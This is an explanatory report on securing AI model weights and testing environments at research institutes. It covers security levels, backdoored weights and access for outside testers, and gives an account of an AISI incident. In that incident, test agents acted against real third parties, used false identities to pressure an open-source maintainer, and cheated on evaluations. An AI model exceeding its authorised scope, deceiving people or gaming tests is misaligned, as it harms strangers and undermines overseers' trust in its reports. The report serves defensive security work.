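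A national supercomputer has better staff but also more users and faster connections. At 100 gigabits a second, which some research centres have, someone could copy out the 140 GB model in 11 seconds. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft comparing AI data centres with research supercomputers (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), warns that when several organisations share hardware, an intruder may break out of one user's workspace and read the memory next to it. It also notes that high-security centres can limit the speed of their gateways. A national facility that did this for everyone would lose its fast connections, which are one of the main reasons to use it.

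Isambard, a family of shared British research supercomputers in Bristol, is designed around zero trust, an approach in which a request gets no special treatment for coming from inside the network. Users log in through a federated system, which accepts users from many institutions, and must give more than one proof of identity. Each person's permissions depend on their role and expire after a set time. These controls would have limited the damage from the theft of private keys from Fugaku, because a stolen key is of little use once the permission behind it has expired.

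RAND includes zero trust at every security level, with stricter versions at higher levels. But zero trust doesn't stop authorised users from copying weights they are allowed to read, or separate projects that share a machine. SL3 requires computers that the organisation shares with nobody else. The FRIDGE project moves closer to this by extending a TRE's rules to part of a supercomputer. DARE UK describes the result as a protected "tenancy" inside the machine, designed for both Isambard-AI and Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge. A tenancy that shared no computers or storage with other users might reach SL3.

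Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. At SL3, RAND expects a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. An institute with 200 employees would need 24 security staff, or 12% of its workforce. Few could afford that alone, so SL3 makes most sense as a service that several institutes share.

A government institute has some advantages that are hard to buy, such as official vetting and guarded buildings. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough for SL5 without government help. A government institute could plausibly reach SL3, and perhaps SL4 for a small system with few users. It would struggle to reach SL4 on rented machines, since RAND suspects that no standard cloud service can meet that level.

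### Designs for the highest level

In 2024, RAND said nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a way to achieve it with existing technology, in data centres that would run trained models (inference) but not train any.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. An intruder who takes over the receiving side of a diode can't use it to send anything back. Engineers would keep the most important components very simple and prove mathematically that they behave as specified. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, not just the cases someone tested.

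RAND accepts that few organisations could work with such a data centre, because it would have limited connections, fixed software and very few people on site. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trial projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes similar choices, including a service whose users can tolerate delays and occasional outages. Comer and Young argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre improves security only to a limited extent, which is the best reason to build a specialised one.

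Thiergart and colleagues are more cautious about timing. They hope for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and are still unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites. But they also want to protect training and research, which need far more flexibility. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its claim that existing technology is enough still has to be tested. A research institute would find the design useful mainly for running a finished model on sensitive questions. A scientist who wanted to retrain the model or install a new package would have to work elsewhere.

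The UK government has set up a joint research programme between its technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to find methods that could work in more ordinary settings. Several of the programme's eight possible research areas extend measures described above, such as making confidential computing easier to verify and monitoring the fast connections between processors, which a thief could use to move from one machine to the next. The programme also aims to extend attestation to the weights themselves and the components of AI agents, so that an institute could prove which model it was running as well as which program.

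In its January call, the government asked which protections operators can add to existing machines and which they have to build in from the start. The answer matters a lot to institutes because they keep supercomputers for years. The government planned to use the responses, due by the end of February, to set research priorities and run technical pilots. It offered no funding at that stage.

### When the institute will publish the weights

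An institute that plans to publish its model weights still needs to protect their integrity, and possibly their secrecy as well. This is true even though RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download.

When an institute plans to publish a model's weights, an intruder who alters them before release can do more harm than one who steals a copy early. For example, an institute might finish training a medical language model in March and plan to publish it in June. In April, an intruder changes the weights so that the model gives dangerous advice whenever a question contains a certain phrase. Ordinary tests don't include the phrase, so the institute publishes the altered model under its own name. Hospitals download it because they trust the institute, and copies spread to other sites.

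To protect the weights from tampering, the institute can calculate their checksum as soon as training ends and store it on a separate system. Testers then confirm that they are testing the same file, two people approve the release, and the institute signs the file with a key that never leaves a hardware device. The institute should publish the checksum on its own website as well as beside the model, so that an intruder would have to break into two places to replace both. After release, a program can compare the public copy with the original every night. These measures cost very little compared with SL3.

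If the intruder had poisoned the training data in January, before there was a checksum, the institute would have signed a harmful model. It therefore also has to protect its data and training code, and keep records that let someone trace how it produced the weights.

The weights need to stay secret until June because the institute may still decide not to publish them. Testers could find that the model reveals patients' records or helps people do something dangerous. If the weights had leaked in April, a decision not to publish would come too late. The institute may also have earlier versions that it never intends to release, such as one from before it trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It should choose its security level assuming the tests might go badly. SL2 is probably enough for a modest medical model, but a model that might turn out to be dangerous needs more.

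### Whether most institutes need high levels

One argument against high security levels is that many of the models institutes hold are small, cheap to retrain, adapted from public weights or meant for publication. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to take a year to steal a model that predicts the length of hospital stays. Strict controls would also slow the research and tempt people to copy weights to their own machines, the same workaround that Arenas and colleagues expect with data. Money spent on shielded rooms can't pay for updates and multi-factor login, which stop attacks that are much more common. RAND itself advises organisations to put one level properly in place before paying for the next.

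Supporters of high security levels reply that the need could arise faster than an institute can respond, since a secure building takes years to plan. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to have SL5 ready in case it becomes strategically important. Institutes may also attract attackers who find AI companies better defended, especially if an institute has an unreleased model on loan from a company. But according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a 2025 report concluded that neither existing data centres nor AI companies could prevent a state from stealing weights.

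If companies with far more money can't keep states out, a university is unlikely to manage it by buying a few of the same controls. This weakens the case for high security levels at a typical institute, which can instead avoid holding weights that would interest a state. For most institutes, a sensible aim is SL2 for unreleased weights, with signatures and checksums for everything they publish. The few that need to study more dangerous models should do so in a shared facility at SL3 or above, and plan it before the first such model arrives.

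## Testing unreleased and dangerous models

An institute that tests another organisation's unreleased model has to prevent theft of the model and stop it from harming outsiders. The company that lends the model will usually require protection from theft in the contract, but the people an AI agent might attack during a test have no contract and don't know that the test is happening. Even if nobody can copy the model's weights from the institute's server, an agent using those weights could still break into a stranger's website.

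### Grades of access

What a thief could take from the institute depends on how much access the company has given it. Outside testers often get only queries, which means they send prompts to the company's servers and read the answers, while the weights stay with the company. Other arrangements go deeper:

| Grade of access | What testers can do | What they can find out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
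| Queries | Send prompts and read answers | Whether the model helps with a dangerous task when asked | Someone trains an imitation on the answers |
| Internal readings | See the probability of each possible word, or the numbers the model calculates on the way to an answer | Whether the model has rare or hidden behaviour | The readings give away the model's size and design |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples | What the model could do if someone trained away its refusals | Someone misuses the altered version |
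| Weights | Inspect or hold the whole model | Anything that current methods can detect | Someone copies the model |
| Staff inside the company | Use internal systems and documents, and question employees | Whether the company's safety claims match its own evidence | Trade secrets reach a rival |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels. AL1 (black-box) allows queries and provides minimal information about the model. AL2 (grey-box) adds some internal readings and substantial information. AL3 (white-box) opens all of the model's internals and provides comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues wanted to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers without defining the term. They suggest AL1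 for a minor update, AL2 for a model with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release the model depends on the test.

Specialists don't yet agree on what each access level includes. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, uses the same three levels but puts fine-tuning at AL2. A company and an institute that agree on "AL2 access" could therefore disagree about whether the testers may retrain the model. Their contract should list the permitted operations instead of naming an access level.

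### Why deeper access makes better tests

Testers with shallow access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability that the model has (a false negative). For example, a model may refuse to help with a cyberattack because it can't, or because its developer trained it to refuse. Testers who have only the public version can't easily tell which. If the developer gives them a version that doesn't refuse and switches off the filters, they can measure the ability itself.

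Internal readings help testers find rare behaviour. Suppose a model chooses a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who ask 100 times have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing that answer. If they can read the model's log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each answer), they will see about −6.9 for the dangerous answer on the first attempt, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.001. Once the model is public and answers a million such questions, it will choose the dangerous answer about 1,000 times.

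Charnock and colleagues also argue that deeper access makes results easier to trust. If testers know how the company ran its own tests, they can check its claims and look for dangers it overlooked. If they keep access to the same version after the company updates the model, other researchers can repeat the test, and the company can't publish only its best runs.

Testers also need time. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest tests in Charnock and colleagues' scheme take more than 20 working days, long enough to design new methods and repeat a test that went wrong. Two extra weeks of queries expose much less of the model than two days of access to its weights. But longer testing takes up the company's staff time and may delay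 the release, which is probably why companies are reluctant to offer it.

### What deeper access adds for an attacker

Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by outside testers unlikely but accept that each kind of access creates a new way for one to happen. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Testers who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters learn how someone could get harmful help from it, and an attacker would value that knowledge even without the weights. People who test models for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

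Hurel and colleagues developed an access–risk matrix from workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It sets kinds of access, from queries to the hardware that runs the model, against seven risks, and gives an indicative severity for each combination. The risks are:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, such as training an imitation on the model's answers
- model manipulation
- bypassing the model's safeguards
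- accidental exposure
- credential compromise
- access persistence, when someone can still get in after the test has ended

Hurel and colleagues separate permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them. Someone who can only read them may steal the model, but someone who can change them may sabotage it, and the company could then release the sabotaged version. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of the model to cause harm, as a possible result of theft or sabotage.

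A matrix like this lets a company and an institute match each control to a risk. Suppose an institute asks to read a model's internal calculations for two weeks. To prevent theft, the company could keep the weights on its own servers and limit how much data leaves them. It could require a second proof of identity in case someone steals a tester's password, and set the accounts to expire when the two weeks end. A tester could still email a screenshot of the results to the wrong person, so the institute would also need rules for handling its findings. Hurel and colleagues assign each control to the company, the tester or both, so each side should be less likely to assume that the other has dealt with a risk.

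The severity ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues point out that there may be risks nobody has publicly identified. Google, which develops such models, supported the paper. The matrix also does not cover open-weight models or access for government regulators.

Charnock and colleagues believe companies can probably manage the risks with safeguards that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts. They also recommend "structured access", in which testers run approved operations on the model's internals through an interface without receiving the weights. The comparison with other industries works well for documents but less well for weights, because a tester who leaks the weights has leaked a copy of the model itself.

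An institute should therefore usually ask for more time and information first, then for internal readings through the company's interface. It should take a copy of the weights only if its research needs methods that the interface can't support. It would then have to protect the weights about as well as the company does, which for the most capable models means one of RAND's higher security levels.

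### Assessors inside the company

A company can also bring the testers to the model. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

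OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

For an institute, the main security advantage of embedding staff at a company is that the model weights stay there. The institute doesn't have to build a secure facility for them, and its staff can examine internal evidence that the company would never send out. But the company controls the building, the computers and the logs, and the institute can't easily repeat the work elsewhere.

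The terms on publication determine how much the public learns from an assessment. Redacting a technical detail may do no harm, but redacting the only example of a failure could mislead readers. An institute should at least insist on the right to state that the company removed something and whether the removal affects the conclusion. Delays matter most just before a release. If assessors finish a week before the launch and agree to wait a month, the public will learn about any problem three weeks after the model becomes available.

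The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority, because examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR has access by agreement with the company. METR now has staff or agreements at two rival companies, so it has to take particular care to avoid the risk that Charnock and colleagues describe, of carrying knowledge from one to the other.

### Testing on a company's goodwill

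A government institute may have no more right to access a model than a non-profit does. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It depends on their goodwill, even though its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

That goodwill proved limited in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* then cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the latest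 models before release. When a reporter asked how long the agreement would last, he replied that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Security can't guarantee access in these circumstances, since even AISI's tightest controls wouldn't have changed US policy, but lax controls would give a company or government an easy reason to refuse.

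### The layers of a sandbox

Institutes run agents in a sandbox because an agent can act by itself, while a model that only answers questions can do little harm during a test unless someone acts on its answers. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes sandboxes as isolated environments for testing agents safely, with restricted access to outside systems and data. This isolation is meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside, whereas a TRE's isolation is mainly meant to keep data from leaving with a researcher.

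Suppose an institute asks an agent to break into a practice network and find a hidden file. A carefully designed sandbox for this test has five layers.

The agent runs its commands on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that staff create for a single run and then delete. The program that sends the conversation to the model and receives its next command should run outside the virtual machine, so that the virtual machine needs no connection to the company that hosts the model. Some institutes instead use containers, which start faster but share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose the host. In March 2026 AISI introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

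**Network.** The virtual machine can reach only the practice network unless staff have approved a particular connection. Staff can supply any software the agent needs from an internal mirror, as TREs do for researchers.

**Credentials.** Each run gets its own passwords and keys, which give access only to what the test requires and expire when the run ends. Staff also have to make sure no researcher's own keys remain on the machine.

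The monitoring system records every command and connection and compares them with what the task should involve. It can alert a person or pause the run until someone has reviewed it.

Staff can stop the agent, disconnect its machine, cancel its credentials and keep a copy of the disk for investigators. They should rehearse these steps before an emergency to check that more than one person has the permissions to carry them out.

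The layers matter because people make mistakes in each one. If someone leaves a network connection open, monitoring may show that the agent has used it, and staff can then shut down the run.

A sandbox can also leak information to the agent inside it. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, an agent identified the institute and one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though staff had taken precautions. Such leaks can compromise the institute's privacy. They can also make test results less reliable, because an agent that can tell who is testing it may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

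### The AI Security Institute's incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes what staff found. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where agents practise attacks, and had run seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions:

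| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect. AISI notified GitHub about the activity, much of which took place there, worked with the company to remove what the agent had left on the site, and contacted others who were affected.

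The agents didn't break out of their virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems, so AISI is right that this was not a sandbox escape. They could reach third parties without escaping because AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI had also arranged for the developers' cyber filters to be off.

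AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July and gone unnoticed for up to about three days. Faster detection would therefore have helped far more than a faster shutdown. An agent that takes one step every ten seconds would take 360 steps in an hour and about 26,000 in three days.

The table suggests that Mythos 5 acted this way in about a fifth of its runs, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and material on a public site, and agents in later runs found and used them. Deleting the virtual machine after each run doesn't remove what an agent has put on the internet, so open internet access made the experiment less reliable as well as less safe.

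AISI identified several causes. The agents kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a configuration mistake made the task appear impossible to the agent within the intended limits. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted outside the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

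The institute also admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and hadn't reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that cheats on a test won't necessarily deceive a stranger, but the finding was a good reason to check what else the agents could reach.

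### What AISI changed, and what remains

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency.

AISI planned to add detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, the only evaluations that lacked them. In these tests, agents with their safety filters off were trying to attack computers, so the controls would have been most useful there. Internet access used to be the default for tests, but staff now have to justify it.

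**Real-time monitoring.** The July alert came from general security monitoring, which detected the traffic afterwards. AISI promised monitoring designed for evaluations, which can flag or block an action outside the task as it happens. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had already warned in response to the incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough.

Test designers now have to assume that a capable agent may try to go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do outside that task. AISI also promised extra checks that each task is set up correctly and that an agent can solve it in the intended way. These checks should remove one of the pressures on the agents in July.

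With these changes in place, AISI resumed most of its evaluation work at the end of September. It also set out to improve how staff make decisions about risk during evaluations, which matters because the open connection in July resulted from a human decision.

AISI describes the changes as a first phase, and "most" means that some tests had not resumed. It had also not finished other work it promised in August. It was still auditing its past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour and discussing an independent review with METR. As of 26 October, its blog had no post devoted to the results of either, though on 23 October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the open-source project. METR has the right expertise for the review, but it works closely with the two companies whose models were involved, so it should explain how it handles those relationships.

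AISI would also need to measure how well its new monitoring works. Suppose 122 runs contain 2,000 steps each, or 244,000 in total, and 19 of those steps are unauthorised actions. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000 would raise about 244 false alarms, or two per run, and only 7% of its alarms would be real even if it caught all 19. Staff could probably tolerate that. If it flagged one harmless step in 100, they would face 20 false alarms per run and might start to approve them without looking. The institute could plant harmless imitations of forbidden actions in its own runs and count how many the monitor catches.

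AISI wasn't alone, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also reached real systems in 2026. In some cases this happened because a supposedly isolated test environment had an internet connection, and in another because models escaped an internal sandbox. The column argues that a tester who discovers a faulty set-up months later should be able to tell each customer whether their runs used it. To do this, an institute has to record the exact configuration of every run and who approved it. An audit like AISI's would be much harder without such records.

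### Australia's guidance

On 12 November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on its cyber security website. The guidance is for organisations that test the cyber abilities of AI models or plan to use agents in cyber defence. It concentrates on riskier tests, where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. AISI's July tests had most of these features.

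The guidance uses "testing harness" to mean everything around the agent, including the controls, tools, monitoring, procedures and supporting systems. This is broader than a virtual machine with a firewall, so an institute also has to design the role of the people who run the test. The guidance is primarily for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, so they can't treat containment as purely technical.

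It recommends that organisations start with threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection. AISI's team, for example, could have asked what else an agent might do with a connection meant for downloading tools. The obvious answer is sending messages, which the team could then have blocked or monitored.

The guidance also recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire soon and that staff can cancel quickly, and tests of the emergency shutdown. It advises organisations to fix weaknesses and use what they learn from incidents in later tests. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. AISI could have told its agents to leave real people alone, which would have been easy and worthwhile, but it would also have needed to block the connection.

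Most of the Australian guidance is ordinary computer security, and AISI's sandboxing guidelines already recommended matching the sandbox to the test. The guidance is useful because it gives smaller institutes a list to work through before their first risky test, so they don't have to learn from an incident of their own.

### Realism and isolation

The best argument for giving agents internet access during tests is that real attackers have it. They look up documentation, download tools and search for information about their targets. An agent that can't do these things may fail at a task it would complete for a criminal, and the developer may then release a model that is more dangerous than it appears. Developers and governments rely on the results, so a false negative could do more damage than a badly contained test.

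An open test puts strangers at risk without their consent. In July the outcome depended on a maintainer who read the code carefully and a member of the public who had the sense to open a suspicious file in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases.

An institute can restore some of the realism lost in an isolated environment by providing a mirror, which can supply many of the tools that AISI's agents needed the internet for. The mirror won't have everything, so staff could record each request that the sandbox refuses, add the harmless items to the mirror and run the test again. If the agent then succeeds, the restriction had kept the test from showing an ability. If it still fails, the remaining refused requests give readers some idea of how far the result might understate what the model can do.

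Simulated networks can also be demanding. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The simulation was therefore enough to reveal a large increase in ability between models. But as the NCSC's Peter Haigh pointed out, it couldn't show whether the models would succeed against a real organisation with a capable security team watching.

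People are harder to simulate than computers. An institute could have its own staff or other AI models play the maintainers of an imaginary software project. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This shows that an institute can observe such behaviour without exposing strangers to it.

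The agent may suspect that a simulation isn't real. It might then behave better than it would outside, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Giving it internet access doesn't solve this problem. AISI couldn't establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. An agent on the open internet that thinks it is in an exercise can hurt real people, and testers learn little from it about how it would behave if it knew the truth.

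Institutes should therefore isolate agents with dangerous abilities by default. They should open a connection only when a simulation can't answer the question, only to named destinations, and only while someone who can stop the run is watching. Tests of whether an agent can deceive people should use only volunteers.

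## People, partners and national-security rules

A sandbox limits what an AI agent can reach, but people hold the logins and decide when to open a connection. An institute therefore has to choose whom to admit and which organisations to work with. Governments use the term "research security" for protecting research from theft, interference and misuse by foreign states or by people and organisations acting for them.

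Information security is broader than research security in one way, because it protects data and machines from anyone, including ransomware gangs with no interest in science. If a visiting scientist memorises an unpublished training method and passes it to a military laboratory at home, research security has failed but no computer control has, because the scientist had permission to see the method. Research integrity means doing and reporting research honestly, for example by declaring conflicts of interest and not inventing results. A professor who hides a paid post at a foreign university has breached research integrity, whether or not they passed anything on.

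Official definitions often blur research security and research integrity. NSERC's *Implementation of the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research & Affiliations of Concern* (2024), a presentation from Canada's main science funder, defines research security as actions that safeguard the integrity of research. This has had consequences in the United States, where prosecutors looking for spies charged scientists with filling in forms incorrectly.

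### Spies, grudges and shared passwords

Institutes apply much the same measures to everyone they admit, but each measure works against some risks and does little about others:

| Measure | A spy | A disgruntled employee | A shared password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Catch a false name or degree | Little help | A second proof at login helps, unless the colleague passes on the code |
| Training | Helps colleagues notice odd requests | Little help | Explains the danger and how to get a proper account |
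| Vetting | May find undeclared posts or funding | Little help if the grievance came later | No help |
| Role-based access | Limits what one person can take | Limits the damage | Limits what the borrowed login opens |
| Prompt removal of leavers | Little help before they leave | Prevents revenge after a dismissal | Closes old accounts that colleagues still use |
| Monitoring | May reveal slow, regular copying | May reveal sudden bulk copying | May show one account in two places at once |

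Role-based access ties permissions to a job, such as "annotator" or "system administrator", and a person who changes jobs loses the old permissions. This limits the damage in all three cases without anyone having to judge a person's character or notice the misuse in time. At UK Biobank, it would have limited what unregistered people could reach with colleagues' logins, though they could still have reached the data those colleagues' jobs involved.

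Vetting means looking into someone's background before giving them access. A university can confirm degrees, call referees and search for undeclared jobs, but it usually can't see intelligence files. The result also goes out of date, so *Guidance for Research Organizations and Funders on Developing a Research Security Plan* (2024), from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends assessing a person's "current and ongoing suitability". Virginia Tech has $300,000 from the US National Science Foundation to interview people who have seen threats to AI research and turn their accounts into realistic training scenarios. Its researchers say few universities produce evidence-based tools of this kind.

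The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows how an insider can get past several controls. A US jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. According to prosecutors, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google from noticing at the time. A colleague also scanned his badge at the office door while he was in China. Comparing badge records with login locations might have exposed him, but identity checks at hiring would have found nothing because he used his real identity.

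Privacy law limits how closely an institute can monitor its staff, especially in Europe. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a worker whose employer had read his private messages. The Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him how closely it would monitor him, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An institute that tells its staff in advance can usually justify logging who opens a model's weights, but it would struggle to justify reading everyone's chats. American employers have more freedom, but researchers who feel watched may move their conversations to private phones, which the institute can't monitor.

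### American rules on disclosure and partners

The US government applies security rules to institutes mainly through grants. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026), a summary from an association of leading research universities, lists the requirements as of February 2026. Six major funders had adopted common forms on which applicants declare their foreign and domestic posts and funding. Five also required applicants to certify that they don't belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme, roughly a scheme through which a country of concern rewards scientists for transferring technology or hiding their ties. Senior researchers must also take security training in the year before they apply, a requirement set to start in May 2026 at the NIH and in August at NASA.

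Mistakes on disclosure forms can be expensive. In August 2026, Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it hadn't disclosed employees' ties to Chinese institutions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon*.

In July 2024 the White House science office issued guidelines that require universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research money to certify that they run a research security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. In February 2026 universities were still waiting for the funding agencies to put this requirement into effect. By April, lawyers were warning that deadlines differed between agencies, as JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* explains.

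Rules on partners have tightened faster. The defence department keeps a list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, named after Section 1286 of a 2018 law. The department may not fund fundamental research in collaboration with these institutions or their employees unless an official grants a waiver. A July 2026 update added prominent civilian universities to the list, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report*.

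On 8 July 2026 the NSF announced a similar ban in a letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. The ban draws on 12 government lists, according to Ohio State's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Senior staff on an NSF project may not work on it with a listed organisation or its employees, and may not hold a post there or accept its research support. The NSF planned to start the ban in the financial year that began on 1 October 2026, but its letter gave no exact date. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in May, would extend such a ban to all federally funded research.

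### Health data and named countries

Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted six "countries of concern" from accessing large sets of Americans' sensitive data. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule applies to health records of more than 10,000 people and human genomes of more than 100, even if the data is de-identified or encrypted.

Suppose an institute holds de-identified scans of 12,000 Americans and wants to hire a company in Shanghai to maintain its servers. It must first meet federal security requirements designed to keep the company from reading the data. If the data were genomes instead of scans, federal rules would forbid the contract. Work done under a federal grant is exempt, but the funder may have its own ban. The NIH, which already requires SP 800-171 for human genomic data, has barred institutions in the six countries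 from its controlled-access databases since April 2025.

The Justice Department's rule mostly depends on where people live and whom they work for. A Chinese citizen living in Boston and working for an American hospital can normally use the scans. Universities are still building procedures for applying the rule. In October 2026, two vice chancellors at the University of California, Los Angeles announced a review process for sharing data with certain countries, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026).

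### Export controls inside the laboratory

Export controls restrict sending certain goods and technology abroad. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. Explaining a controlled chip design to a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in California may therefore require a licence.

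These controls don't cover technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, so most university research is exempt. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* traces the principle to a Reagan-era directive and warns that officials may narrow it. Researchers can lose the exemption by accepting commercial or security limits on publication.

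When an institute borrows an unreleased model, the company's contract will probably forbid the institute to publish technical details, so those details may no longer count as fundamental research. If they are also on the control list, the institute may need a licence for each foreign member of the team. It should settle this with the company before anyone logs in. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

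### Britain and Canada

Britain relies more on advice. Since 2019, two government security agencies have advised researchers, through their Trusted Research guidance, to consider who their partner is, who funds it and how someone could misuse the results. The guidance is voluntary, but export and investment laws also apply.

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects, including AI, to obtain a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa. Officials look at the applicant's past studies, funding and planned research. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other allies are exempt.

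Under Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, federal funders refuse a grant if the research aims to advance a listed technology and any researcher on the grant is affiliated with a listed organisation or receives its money or help in kind. The University of Guelph notes that the funders have applied this to competitions launched since 1 May 2024. A visiting post at a listed university therefore disqualifies an AI researcher but not a historian. The rule covers current ties, so a researcher can qualify by resigning a post. Applicants to the Canada Foundation for Innovation's *Research security* scheme must also promise not to form such ties until they have submitted the project's last financial report.

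Canada calls its approach "country and company agnostic", but the list of about 100 organisations it published in January 2024 included only organisations in China, Iran or Russia. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Federal Policies* warns that an organisation missing from the list may still be a risk.

### CIFAR's research security plan

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) in Toronto funds international networks of scientists and runs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute. The Canadian government requires such organisations to have a research security plan as a condition of its funding. Under guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), they should describe how they will assess the sensitivity of research, check partners and affiliations, reduce risks, and record who made each decision and why.

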